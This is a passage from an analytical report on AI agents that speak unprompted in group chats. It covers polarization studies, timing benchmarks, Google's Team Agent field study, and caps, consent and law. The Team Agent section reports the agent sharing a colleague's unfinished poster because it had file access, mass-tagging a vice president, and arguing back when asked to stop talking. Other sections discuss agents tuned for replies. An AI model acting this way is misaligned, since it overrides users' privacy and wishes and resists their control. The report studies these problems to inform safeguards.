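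Bail's bots passed on messages from well-known opponents and couldn't discuss them, while Li's participants met two strangers who could answer questions and concede points. This may explain why disagreement backfired only in Bail's case, although no experiment has compared the two directly. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also suggests that the source matters. Its chatbots reduced polarization by playing a member of the user's own party who disagreed, or a member of the other party who agreed. A group agent would have to pretend to have a party to copy this, so the finding is more useful as a warning that members may hold their views more firmly when the agent objects if they come to see it as speaking for the other side.

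Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, compared an opposing chatbot with two others, all running on GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. Each of the 83 participants, most of them in their twenties, talked with one of the chatbots about whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. They then discussed the same question with a member of the research team, who followed a script, disagreeing at first and gradually moving towards agreement.

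| Chatbot | Participants whose position changed after the chatbot | Replies to the human that expressed agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always disagreed | 59% (16 of 27) | 31% |
| Gave both sides | 31% (9 of 29) | 39% |
| Always agreed | 33% (9 of 27) | 49% |

The opposing chatbot changed significantly more minds than the balanced one. It also changed more minds than the agreeing one, but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.056 by the same kind of test). People trusted the opposing chatbot less, though they often credited it with stronger reasoning. People who had used the agreeing chatbot later agreed more often with a human who was contradicting them, which few critics of sycophancy would predict.

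Song and colleagues recorded only whether people supported the statement, opposed it or had no clear position. Someone who went from mild to fierce support would count as unchanged, so the experiment can't show whether the agreeing chatbot made anyone more extreme. The chatbots also spoke to people before the discussion and took no part in it.

An agent that disagrees for the sake of it, like the devil's advocates in earlier experiments, may help a group even if it doesn't win the argument. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who took advice from a panel of AIs relied on it too much when all the AIs agreed, and a single dissenting AI eased the pressure to conform. In the sailing chat, one objection from the agent might be enough for the seasick friend to speak up. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) describes another option for groups whose members all agree, an agent that speaks for people who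 aren't present.

Groups can also become one-sided because the people who disagree leave. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) let 711 people discuss divisive political topics in small chat rooms and switch rooms whenever they liked. An AI privately suggested messages they could send. The rooms became more mixed when the suggestions took other members' views into account, but people stayed about as sorted by opinion as before when the suggestions reflected only the user's own opinion. Asking people to consider others' views in their messages without the AI's help had no detectable effect. The AI never spoke in the rooms, but the result suggests that an agent that does speak could gradually make a group more or less one-sided by affecting who stays. For example, if Lena mutes the chat because the agent always backs Tom,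 the friends who remain will agree more than they used to.

### A trial in groups that already agree

Simulated groups can't replace this research yet. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tried to reproduce group polarization with groups made up only of language models. The models discussed the question, but the groups didn't become more extreme. Groups with starting ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 settled 0.58 points closer to the centre of the scale. Because simulated users don't polarize, a company that tested its agent on them could wrongly conclude that the agent was safe.

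Li and colleagues came closest to a test with people. Before the discussion, some of their participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked neutral questions about their views. Extremity then rose by 0.24 points during the discussion in one-sided groups, compared with 0.36 in those that had watched the video. The difference wasn't significant, but the experiment had only about 30 one-sided groups in each condition. Judging from the reported p-values, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.32 points or so, which is about as large as the whole shift. The chatbot may therefore have prevented a third of the polarization, or none of it.

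A better trial would recruit groups of three people who already agree, on a subject such as whether their town should ban cars from its centre. Researchers would randomly assign each group to one of five conditions:

- no agent
- an agent that supports the majority with new arguments
- an agent that adds missing arguments from a balanced list
- an agent that praises the most strongly worded message and adds no arguments
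- a commercial agent with its ordinary settings

The first three agents would post equally often. Members would rate their views privately before the chat, straight after it and a month later. If groups vary as much as Li's did, about 120 groups per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of an agent that increased or reduced the usual shift by half. The experiment would need 600 groups and 1,800 people in total, around one and a half times the size of Li's.

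Comparing the agent that argues with the one that only praises would show whether arguments or approval shift people's views more. Comparing the commercial agent with the others would show which of them real products resemble. Researchers could then repeat the trial with groups of friends, who have already heard most of each other's arguments and may react differently to an agent that offers new ones.

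## Can agents tell when to speak and when to stay silent?

An agent with no preference about what a group chooses can still harm the group by speaking at the wrong moment. Suppose the six friends are close to agreeing on a weekend when their agent posts that the island's best seafood restaurant has reopened. The news is true and will be useful later, but three people reply about the restaurant, Lena's question about the 14th scrolls out of sight, and the friends don't settle on a date that night.

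### What an interruption costs

The most obvious burden is reading time. A message that takes 15 seconds to read uses five minutes of a 20-person chat's combined time if everyone reads it. An agent that posts six of these a day uses half an hour. Each member loses only 90 seconds, so a group may put up with a loss of time it would never approve as a daily meeting. If one of the 20 was concentrating and needs ten minutes to get back into the work, the time lost to one message triples to 15 minutes.

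Horvitz's rule weighs costs like these against the benefit of speaking. But an agent that stays silent now can still speak later, so it should also ask whether a better moment is coming. Suppose the agent knows that the last ferry on Sunday leaves at 4, and the friends are still discussing houses. Posting this now is worth 2 units to them after the cost of reading it, because most will have forgotten it by the time they plan the journey home. If the agent waits until they get to the journey, the message will be worth 10. Write v for the value now, V for the value at the better moment, and q for the probability that this moment comes. If the message is worthless otherwise, the agent should speak now only if

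v > q × V

With these numbers, the agent should speak now only if the chance of a better moment is below 20%. If the chance is 70%, waiting is worth 7 units. The message would pass Horvitz's rule at either moment, so an agent that only compares speaking with silence will post it too early. But if Tom is about to pay for non-refundable tickets on a 6 o'clock ferry that doesn't exist, the agent should speak at once.

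### Four ways to build a speaking gate

In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether language models could predict who would speak next in a group chat. GPT-4o was correct 70% of the time when a message was addressed to someone, but only 12% of the time when anyone could answer, which is about the same as guessing.

In one study, 24 people chatted on Slack in groups of three, then reviewed the conversation and explained why they had spoken or held back. Relevance was the most common motive, with 77 mentions. Filling a gap in information and keeping participation balanced were each mentioned 33 times. One reason people held back was that someone else seemed about to speak.

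The resulting agent forms a few short private thoughts after each message or ten-second pause. A language model rates each thought from 1 to 5 on how strongly a participant would want to voice it, using eight motives drawn from the interviews. The agent posts the best thought if its score passes a threshold, and keeps the others in case they become relevant. It can therefore hold a thought that scores badly now, but it immediately posts one that scores well, even if that thought would be more useful ten messages later.

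The score also rises by 2% for every step the agent has been silent, to imitate a person's wish to stay part of the conversation. A thought rated 3.4 reaches about 4.1 after ten steps, even though the thought itself is no better. This rule may suit a simulated friend, but a group doesn't benefit when an assistant speaks just because it has been silent for a while.

Twelve people, in pairs, tried three settings of this agent in casual Slack chats. Liu and colleagues had set the thresholds by trial and error. Six people liked the middle setting best, four preferred one that talked almost constantly, and two preferred the most selective one, which seven rated the worst. A quiet third member is awkward in a chat about hobbies, so people in a 20-person work channel might well rank the settings in the opposite order.

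GroupGPT uses a small model to decide whether a large one should write. To train and test the small model, Shen and colleagues collected 2,500 stretches of conversation from nearly 50 real group chats. GPT-4o labeled where an assistant should step in, and three people corrected the labels in the test set. The small model's decisions about whether to speak matched those labels 83.4% of the time, compared with 58% for a prompted GPT-4o. In a separate trial, users rated the timing 4.38 out of 5 for the full system and 3.11 without the small model.

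The labels deliberately favour speaking, however, because the researchers wanted to avoid missed opportunities. Shen and colleagues think the large models scored poorly because they were too conservative for this standard. A group that values quiet might prefer those models.

ProACT speaks when it detects a breakdown in collaboration. Yang and colleagues tested it on 3,244 moments from software discussions, meetings and synthetic chats, half of them labelled as moments for silence. When asked only for the next message, GPT-5.4 always wrote one. With ProACT's diagnosis, it spoke at 39.3% of the moments labelled for silence and roughly 70% of those labelled for speech. Another language model judged most of the extra messages appropriate, but nobody asked the people in the conversations whether they agreed.

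Real chats probably contain far fewer moments that call for an agent. If only five messages in every 100 do, these rates would produce three or four warranted replies and 37 unwarranted ones. Bot detectors have the same problem when bots are rare, and can flag more humans than bots. Small talk may prompt fewer unwarranted replies than the discussions in this test, but the rate would have to fall a long way before most of the agent's replies were warranted.

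Jarvis has the narrowest target, speaking only about facts that a shared document can settle. It keeps a list of unresolved problems, waits until it has detected the same one twice, and checks whether someone has already fixed it before speaking. The researchers tested it on synthetic discussions of 180 research papers. *Jarvis* reports that when speakers corrected their own false claim, the agent stayed silent 97% of the time, compared with 16% without the waiting and the check. The full agent also stayed silent on 23% of the false claims that nobody corrected, mostly ones taken from a different paper, which it had no way to look up.

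Jarvis also worked in video calls with 23 people, where a badly timed remark is worse because nobody can skim speech or save it for later. Of the 164 interventions it prepared, 163 were at least partly correct. Fourteen people thought it intervened about the right amount, five too much and four too little. The person leading each call made errors on purpose, so the agent had many chances to intervene. Waiting a turn or two also does little harm when the problem is a wrong number in a report. The friends can't decide whether to hire a boat by checking a document, so this gate would stay silent through most of their chat.

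### Timing judged by the people in the conversation

The best test of timing so far is PITCH (Proactive Intervention Timing in CHat), a benchmark from October 2026 described in *When Should AI Chime In?*. The researchers had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four to plan a trip or event or discuss a research question. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 messages containing facts that could have helped, such as prices or a relevant study. Group members marked the ideal place for each message in the transcript and the range they would accept, or said it shouldn't appear. They then saw each other's choices and could change their own.

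The researchers removed wording that gave away a message's position and tested 15 models in 28 configurations. In the live test, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to post the message. Its decision to post was final. In an easier test, the model read the whole transcript and chose where the message should go. People recruited online, who hadn't been in the conversations, also took the live test.

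| Who placed the message | At a turn some member considered ideal | Within some member's acceptable range | Before anyone's range began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| Models, live with a five-turn lookahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | – |
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | – |
| Outside people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | – |

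Models nearly always found an acceptable place to post when they could read the whole transcript. When they had to decide live, they posted 27% of the way through the conversation on average, while the participants' ideal places averaged 49%. Only 1% of live placements came too late for every participant.

Part of the problem is that a live agent has to decide at every turn whether to speak. Suppose a message becomes acceptable after 20 turns, and on each of those turns the model has a 3% chance of wrongly posting it. The probability that it waits all 20 turns is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so it posts too early about 46% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model that is right on 97% of individual turns could do as badly as the models in PITCH.

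The comparison doesn't clearly show that people time their turns better than agents. The 19% is an average over all the configurations, and the best one, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning switched on, chose an ideal turn 32.8% of the time, well above the human outsiders' 23.7%. The paper gives the number of human placements as 192 in one place and 331 in another. With either number, a rough calculation suggests that the gap between 19% and 23.7% could be due to chance. The researchers also excluded people who seemed to pick the first available turns without reading, which was reasonable but would have made the remaining people look more patient. The test does show that deciding live when to speak is hard for outsiders, whether human or AI.

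### Relevance is not enough

To find out why models decided to speak, the researchers also used a language model to classify 4,349 reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before answering. In 92.8% of them, the justification was that the message fitted the current point in the conversation. In another 7%, it was that the moment itself was right. Models explicitly considered waiting in only about six traces (0.14%).

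In terms of the ferry example, the models checked whether v was above zero but almost never estimated q. That would explain why they posted so early, since a subject usually comes up several times before the group is ready to settle it. It may also explain why looking five turns ahead helped so little, because a model that doesn't consider waiting gains little from the extra turns. But the researchers asked the models only whether to post the message now, and haven't yet tested whether asking about waiting would help. The models' written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced their decisions.

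People rely on relevance too, as the Slack interviews showed, but they also consider who else wants to talk. In PITCH, participants often disagreed about the ideal turn for a message. Everyone who placed a given message chose the same turn for only 30% of messages, and for one message in ten their choices were at least 19 turns apart. Most participants kept their choice after seeing the others'. One group's message suggesting snacks made sense both when food first came up and when the subject returned much later.

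The ranges of turns that people found acceptable overlapped more. For 77% of messages, at least one turn suited everyone who judged the message. For the other 23%, even an agent that knew each person's wishes perfectly could not have suited everyone.

PITCH tests the timing of messages that are worth delivering. The participants wrote the messages to be useful, and only 4% of judgments were that a message shouldn't appear. An agent in a real chat also has to recognise when its own idea isn't worth posting. Because the transcripts were fixed, the test couldn't show how a message would have changed the rest of the conversation.

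### Five months with Google's Team Agent

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a study Google researchers published in September 2026, shows what happens when an agent's messages have practical effects. More than 20 teams at one large technology company used the agent, called Team Agent, over five months. It joined their chats and documents, where it could file bugs, schedule meetings, answer questions and comment on how people talked to each other without being asked. The deployment produced over 41,000 conversational turns, more than 11,000 of them from the agent. Researchers who hadn't helped build it interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, choosing people with both good and bad opinions of it.

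One team member had an unfinished poster in the team's shared folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the owner said it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted the link. The link was accurate and relevant, but the owner didn't want anyone to see the poster yet. The agent had taken its access to the file as permission to share it.

On another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because the vice president belonged to the team. It also left a batch of comments on shared documents, treating differences between versions as contradictions. Many developers lost time the next morning checking the notifications. The comments took people's attention just as unprompted chat messages would.

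Team Agent also mistook debate for conflict. When members of one team were offering different points of view in a discussion, it suggested they meet to sort out their disagreement. "No, we're doing fine discussing right here in the chat," one of them recalled thinking. Another interviewee pointed out that such a suggestion creates an obligation, because someone then has to turn down a meeting that neither colleague wanted.

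Sometimes the agent's message stopped other people from speaking. One interviewee described a "bystander effect" in which someone asks for help, the agent responds, and colleagues assume the problem is being handled. The person asking may then get no help. Measuring reading time or counting replies would miss this harm, and a reply count might make the exchange look like a success.

The agent also helped. When a technical lead asked it for an interesting design document, it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier and everyone had overlooked, and the lead approved it. In a channel with 1,500 members, it nudged two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread. If every member spent 15 seconds reading a message, that would take more than six hours of the company's time, so a nudge like this can easily save more time than it takes. The agent also found a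 bug using an approach that one interviewee thought no human would have tried.

One interviewee was grateful when Team Agent suggested turning a long exchange into a meeting, but a similar suggestion irritated a team that was having a debate. An agent that makes this suggestion whenever an exchange runs long will do so in both cases. To make only the welcome suggestion, it has to know whether the people involved are stuck or enjoying themselves, and even a human outsider might not be able to tell from the transcript.

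These interviews show what kinds of harm occur, but not how common each is. The interviewers asked everyone about a time the agent had a negative effect, and people remember an embarrassing poster better than routine messages. Some interviewees thought their teams had begun to use the chat less or speak less freely, but Qadri and colleagues didn't measure either. The company's logs could show how often people ignored, corrected or muted the agent. The developers had also made Team Agent unusually forward to learn how people would react, so a more restrained product should cause fewer of these incidents.

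### What better models would fix

Better models would probably prevent some of these mistakes. The PITCH configurations ranged from 6.2% to 32.8% on the live test, so the choice of model already matters a great deal. Developers have released newer models since. Some of Team Agent's errors also look like failures of understanding. Someone who says they can't wait to show you a poster hasn't shown it to you yet, and a model that accounted for this might not have shared the link. A better model should also take into account that vice presidents rarely fix bugs.

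Developers can train agents directly on when to speak. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) trained models on 16,000 group conversations written by a language model. After ordinary training, the models missed about half of the moments when they should have spoken. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good choices, they missed about a fifth. Because a language model also wrote the agent's part in these conversations, the trained models mostly learned when another AI would have spoken.

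The rewards in that training gave different weights to missing a chance to speak and interrupting needlessly. Someone has to choose those weights, and a more capable model can't work out the right ones from the transcript. A company that wants more replies could give more weight to missed chances.

Other mistakes happen because the agent lacks information that isn't in the chat. For example, it can't see that a developer needs a quiet morning, and asking would itself be an interruption. Better predictions also can't resolve disagreements between members, who wanted different things for 23% of the messages in PITCH. In those cases, the agent can at best predict whom it will annoy.

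A better model will also find more useful things to add. Suppose an agent now finds something useful to add after 10 of every 100 messages in a 20-person channel, and its successor does so after 40. If each person spends 15 seconds reading each addition, the group's total reading time rises from 50 minutes to 200. Each of the 40 messages might be worth five minutes of the group's time if it were the only one, but colleagues who are busy answering the agent have less time for each other. PITCH can't detect this problem because it tests each message on its own. A gate that evaluates messages the same way would let all 40 through.

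## Which limits on unprompted speech would work?

A cap of ten agent posts in every 100 messages would stop most of those 40 messages and save the 20 people in the channel 150 minutes of combined reading time. Caps are also easy to explain and check. But they limit only how much an agent posts, and the harm also depends on what its speaking gate selects for.

### Caps and narrow triggers

A cap can limit an agent's messages per day or its share of turns, or set a minimum gap between its messages. The student teams' agent, Alex, was limited to about 30% of turns. In a chat of six friends and an agent, an equal share would be one message in seven, or 14%, so a 30% cap could let the agent talk more than anyone else. Nobody seems to have compared the same agent with and without a cap, so any number chosen is a guess.

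The island chat shows how a cap can backfire. The agent has drafted three messages: the ferry time (worth +5 to the friends, 1 reply), a teasing question (+1, 4 replies) and a jab about the bill (−4, 7 replies). If the values simply add up, the friends get:

| How the agent chooses | No cap | Cap of one message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By value to the group | +6 (ferry time and question) | +5 (ferry time) |
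| By expected replies | +2 (all three) | −4 (jab) |

The friends lose 1 unit under the cap if the agent is helpful, but 6 if it is tuned on replies, because that agent would drop all its other messages before the jab.

An agent can also use up its allowance too early, as the models in the timing tests probably would. It might then have to stay silent while Tom buys tickets for a ferry that doesn't exist. The cap therefore needs an exception for serious mistakes, defined narrowly enough that the operator can't stretch it.

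Narrow triggers, which let an agent speak only in specific situations, reduce false alarms. They work best when software can check the trigger against a record, as Jarvis does with facts in a shared document. Team Agent, which Google tested on its own teams, had much broader triggers, some of which required it to judge a mood or an intention. Qadri and colleagues report that it turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and privately reproached someone for the tone of a sarcastic joke.

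Much of what helps groups decide well, such as noticing that everyone has agreed too soon, takes judgment. Triggers based on counts can partly replace that judgment. For example, an agent can detect that a member hasn't posted in the last 20 messages, although it can't tell whether they are upset or just busy.

### A raised hand

An agent that speaks only when invited can't interrupt anyone. Johnson and colleagues tested three arrangements for a voice agent called Lisa. In one, it waited at the edge of a video call with a silent raised hand. More participants chose this one as their overall favourite than either of the others. Pairs often worked out their own ideas before inviting Lisa to speak, and Lisa mostly developed those ideas instead of supplying new ones.

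But a raised hand is a kind of unprompted message. Lisa's hand made people curious, but it didn't always mean that Lisa had something relevant to add, because the software raised it without checking whenever Lisa hadn't spoken for more than two minutes. An operator that wanted more conversation could shorten that interval, and the group would still seem to be inviting the agent freely.

Sending Lisa away was harder than inviting it in, because the other person might ask, "Why'd you kick her out?" Johnson and colleagues suggest that an agent could leave on its own when people stop engaging with it. A simpler rule would allow the agent one message per invitation, so nobody would have to dismiss it.

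The raised hand should also show what the agent wants to say, for example "missing fact" or "someone hasn't spoken". Otherwise the group has to allow the interruption to find out whether it is worthwhile.

### Private suggestions and public labels

Private suggestions avoid embarrassing quiet people, and the rest of the group doesn't have to read them. Results from the slogan-writing experiment support using them instead of naming people in public, and in the hiring experiment they worked as well as messages to the whole group.

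The risk of private messages is that the rest of the group can't see the agent's influence. In one case, a private chat with Lisa turned a discussion of tea towards trade. Johnson and colleagues propose leaving visible traces of private interactions. A trace that named Lena as the person who needed encouragement would expose what the private message was meant to keep private, so the group chat could show that the agent sent two private invitations to speak today, without naming who received them.

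Labels address deception and misplaced responsibility. A useful label on an unprompted message would state that an AI wrote it, that nobody asked for it, what triggered it and who runs the agent. An agent's emoji reactions should be labeled too. One of Qadri's interviewees said that colleagues use reactions to show that someone has seen a message or dealt with it, so a reaction from an agent makes it unclear whether a person has done so. When someone asks for help, the label could add that no person has taken on the request yet, which might reduce the bystander effect that another interviewee described.

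Oda and colleagues call transparent labels essential to governing platforms. Labels don't seem to make people much harder to influence, but they let people audit an agent, complain about it or remove it.

They also depend on the operator's honesty, which makes them useless against a swarm whose operator is willing to lie. Schroeder and colleagues propose stronger proof of where messages come from, but warn that proving someone is human isn't enough. Millions of people lack formal identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. The researchers also want companies to disclose within 24 hours whether an account is human or automated. That may be soon enough for an election campaign, but the residents could have hired the roofing firm by then.

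### Consent and removal

Requiring every member's consent prevents one enthusiast from imposing an agent on everyone else, but it becomes very restrictive as groups grow. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, a group of six will accept the agent 53% of the time (0.9⁶) and a group of 20 only 12% (0.9²⁰).

In practice, people don't decide independently. Someone who sees five friends say yes may go along to avoid being difficult, so the app should collect answers privately and report only whether the agent may join. Consent also goes out of date. Claude Tag's unprompted replies, for example, went from optional to standard within about two months. A group should have to agree again after a change like that, and whenever someone new joins.

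Members can easily mute an agent for themselves, but others can still react to what it posts. Letting any member silence it for everyone, as Claude Tag does, protects a minority but makes the agent easy to shut off. If each of 20 people in a channel has a 5% chance of switching it off in a given month, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A private vote, in which two or three people together can silence the agent for a week, would make it harder to shut off and would spare members the awkwardness that kept Lisa in the call.

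### Team Agent's controls

Team Agent already had many of these protections:

- Every member signed an opt-in agreement before the agent joined their team.
- Teams could set a list of people whom the agent was allowed to message privately.
- Adding #NoAgent to a message, document or bug report prevented the agent from reading it.
- Teams could remove the agent from a chat, or withdraw its access to files, at any time.
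- The agent couldn't use what people told it one-to-one when it spoke in the group.

Even so, one interviewee said the agent had been "thrust upon us". Another objected to its private messages and couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. The list of permitted recipients was supposed to prevent this, but Qadri and colleagues point out that such a list depends on how a team's administrator explains it and sets it up. People who signed accepted the agent's presence, but they may not have expected it to comment on their manners. One person came to feel they had to be "super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints.

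Speakers have to remember to use the #NoAgent tag each time, and the tag draws colleagues' attention to whatever is sensitive. Some people preferred to move discussions of hiring into chats without the agent.

No interviewee was completely satisfied with the separation between private and group memory. One wanted the agent to act on private information with discretion, as a good program manager would. Others worried that the separation was too weak, because a team could use one agent with a shared memory in several channels, and what it learned among 20 people might reach a channel of 1,500. Stricter separation would reassure them but frustrate the first interviewee. Another interviewee noted that even engineers sometimes can't tell which information they may share widely.

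Asking the agent to be quiet also caused problems. When an engineering lead told it in a team channel to stop talking, it privately asked the lead to give such feedback offline. The lead was impressed and shared the exchange, but a junior employee might have taken the message as a rebuke and never asked again. Someone else asked the agent to respond less often. It agreed, but that person didn't know what had changed in its memory. The agent should therefore accept a request to stop without arguing, and the request should change a setting that everyone can see.

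People who felt that their team had chosen the agent forgave more of its mistakes. One compared it to a puppy, not yet trustworthy but full of potential. This suggests that a control has little value to someone who doesn't know about it or had no part in setting it. It doesn't prove that choosing an agent makes people more tolerant, since teams that like experimenting are more likely to choose one in the first place.

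Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams decide for themselves whether to adopt an agent, rather than having management impose one. They also call for:

- separate software permissions for agents
- distinct markers on actions that an AI starts
- an easy way to undo those actions
- a clear record of who is responsible for the agent
- a code of conduct that can reserve some spaces for people

They didn't test these remedies, and the first could fail in the same way as the opt-in agreement if a manager makes the expected answer clear.

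### Initiative in stages

Their other main recommendation is to give an agent more initiative only as it earns trust. One interviewee said of Team Agent, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Another interviewee's team treated the agent like a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes.

An agent could start by answering only when someone tags it. It could then signal when it has something to say, and later post unprompted in a few agreed situations. To move up a stage, it might need ten contributions in a row that members privately rate as welcome. An agent whose contributions are unwelcome 20% of the time would pass that test on a first attempt only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Unlimited attempts would make the test much easier to pass, so the operator should limit them.

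Success at one task is weaker evidence of an AI's other abilities than it would be of a person's. One interviewee remarked that an agent could be great at debugging and still get the social norms wrong. Good answers to direct questions are therefore poor evidence that an agent knows when to interrupt. The raised-hand stage provides better evidence, because the group can judge the agent's timing before letting it speak freely. An agent should go back a stage when its underlying model is replaced, because the group's experience was with a different system.

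### Limits on purpose

An agent that is clearly labelled, has everyone's consent and rarely speaks can still choose messages because they are likely to get replies. Preventing this requires limiting what the operator optimises the agent for.

The most direct limit is to keep engagement metrics out of the agent's training and out of its decisions about when to speak and which draft to post. The ban must also cover the choice of which version to release, because an operator who releases whichever version gets more use is still selecting for engagement. An operator could still count replies to detect faults, such as an update that makes the agent post twice as often.

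Outsiders can't verify compliance with this limit by reading a chat, so auditors would need access to training records and release decisions. They would also have to check for substitute measures, such as the helpfulness ratings that rose when Alex wrote more.

Publishing the gate's objective would help auditors know what to check. "Useful and timely" is too vague. A better statement would give the relative weights of a missed opportunity and an unwanted interruption, define whose time counts, and name the measure the company uses to choose which version to release. Under Horvitz's rule, for example, a gate that weights the two equally should speak only when it estimates a more than 50% chance that the help is wanted. A trained gate may not follow the published weights, so researchers could run the agent on test conversations and check whether it speaks about as often as those weights imply.

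The most informative check is a randomised trial with a silent agent. Before the trial starts, each group writes down its own goals, such as booking a house by Friday or giving everyone a say. Researchers then randomly assign each group an agent that can post or one that stays silent. The silent agent still reads the chat, decides when to speak and drafts messages, but the software holds them back. Researchers can then compare what happened after the agent spoke with what happened after it would have spoken. Oda and colleagues used a similar control on Reddit, where they selected control posts by the same criteria as the rest but only monitored what the writers did next.

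If 60% of groups meet their main goal with a silent agent, a trial would need about 360 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% with an active one. A company with thousands of customers could easily run a trial of that size. It should register the trial in advance, so that it can't publish only the favourable results.

However, a silent agent is still present, and Team Agent made some people feel watched. If members are less candid because an agent is reading the chat, both conditions will be affected, and comparing them won't detect the harm. Adding a third set of groups with no agent would show the effect of its presence. Goals such as "have fun" also need ratings from the members, because a high message count could come from a quarrel.

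### What developers and platforms promise

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes OpenAI as saying that it isn't trying to maximise the time people spend with ChatGPT. In the same statement, from August 2025, OpenAI said that it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it regards this as a sign of usefulness. Return visits are also an engagement metric, so OpenAI's promise addresses only part of the problem.

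OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, goes further. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a section called "No other objectives", which puts users' benefit ahead of revenue and of time on the site that doesn't benefit them. In October, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

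The October text that Mowshowitz quotes warns against optimising for "immediate approval" and against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. This is good guidance for a single user, but it is harder to apply when Tom wants the agent to keep suggesting boats and Lena wants it to stop. The value of care is more relevant to a group because, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes attending to everyone affected and following social and professional norms. The update also lets users override the rule about controlling an action's side effects, which they couldn't do before. If an unwanted post counts as a side effect, one member might be able to waive a protection that the others rely on.

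Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone's wellbeing is engaging. It also lets an operator give some users authority over certain matters but not others, which suits a workplace better than a group of friends, where nobody is in charge. Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour, but neither is a published objective for a speaking gate.

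Platforms can impose limits on every agent at once, as Telegram does by default. A bot added to a group as an ordinary member receives only commands, replies to its own messages and other messages meant for it, unless its developer turns this "privacy mode" off. In this mode, the bot can't interrupt the rest of the conversation because it can't read it. The group's member list shows whether each bot has access to all messages. But a group administrator can also give a bot full access by making it an administrator, without asking the other members.

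Reddit relies more on custom. According to Oda and colleagues, its community encourages developers to follow a voluntary code called the "Bottiquette" and put the word "bot" in an account's name, and members of each forum do much of the policing. This works for people who want others to recognise their bots, but it did not stop the Zurich accounts, which used human personas and posted for months in a forum that bans undisclosed AI.

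### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act covers labelled agents, but it restricts only the most harmful kinds of influence. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers groups as well as individuals, and an operator can break it without intending the harm. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to the compliance site Agent Liability EU.

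Article 5 applies even to labelled agents, but its requirement of significant harm excludes most of what an agent does in a chat. A slanted restaurant poll wouldn't meet that requirement, and a few jabs about a bill probably wouldn't either. Deceiving residents into hiring an incompetent roofing firm might. A separate clause bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in seriously harmful ways, which could matter in a family chat that includes children.

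Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Providers must make this clear by the first interaction at the latest, so someone who joins a chat in its third week needs to know too. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that these duties took effect on August 2, 2026. An amending law that July, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the act. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

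The same article requires providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a form that software can detect. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* reports that systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply. These marks could help a platform look for hidden agents, but members of a chat won't see them, and rewording a message may remove them. According to the law firm COBALT, the European Commission has issued guidelines on Article 50, and there is a voluntary code on marking content.

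California's bot disclosure law, in effect since July 2019, is narrower. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot online to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages and so sell them something or influence their vote. Hidden agents promoting a roofing firm fit that description, but the law defines "online" as public-facing sites and apps, so it may not cover private chats. A labelled agent complies by clearly disclosing what it is.

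The state's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or productivity. Claude in a company's Slack channel should therefore be exempt, though a chatty assistant in a friends' chat might be covered, depending on how much it acts as a companion. Operators of covered systems must disclose that the system is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

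An early draft of that bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement, use or replies. Lawmakers removed this requirement before passing the bill.

| Law | Applies since | Effect on a labelled agent in a group chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 5 | February 2, 2025 | Bans manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
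| AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026 | Requires disclosure, which a clear label provides |
| California bot law | July 1, 2019 | No further duty once the agent discloses what it is |
| California companion chatbot law | January 1, 2026 | May cover a social companion, but not a purely workplace assistant |

None of these laws requires a group's consent, limits how often an agent speaks, or stops an operator from tuning it on replies, unless the result is harmful enough to breach Article 5.

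### Keeping the benefits of facilitation

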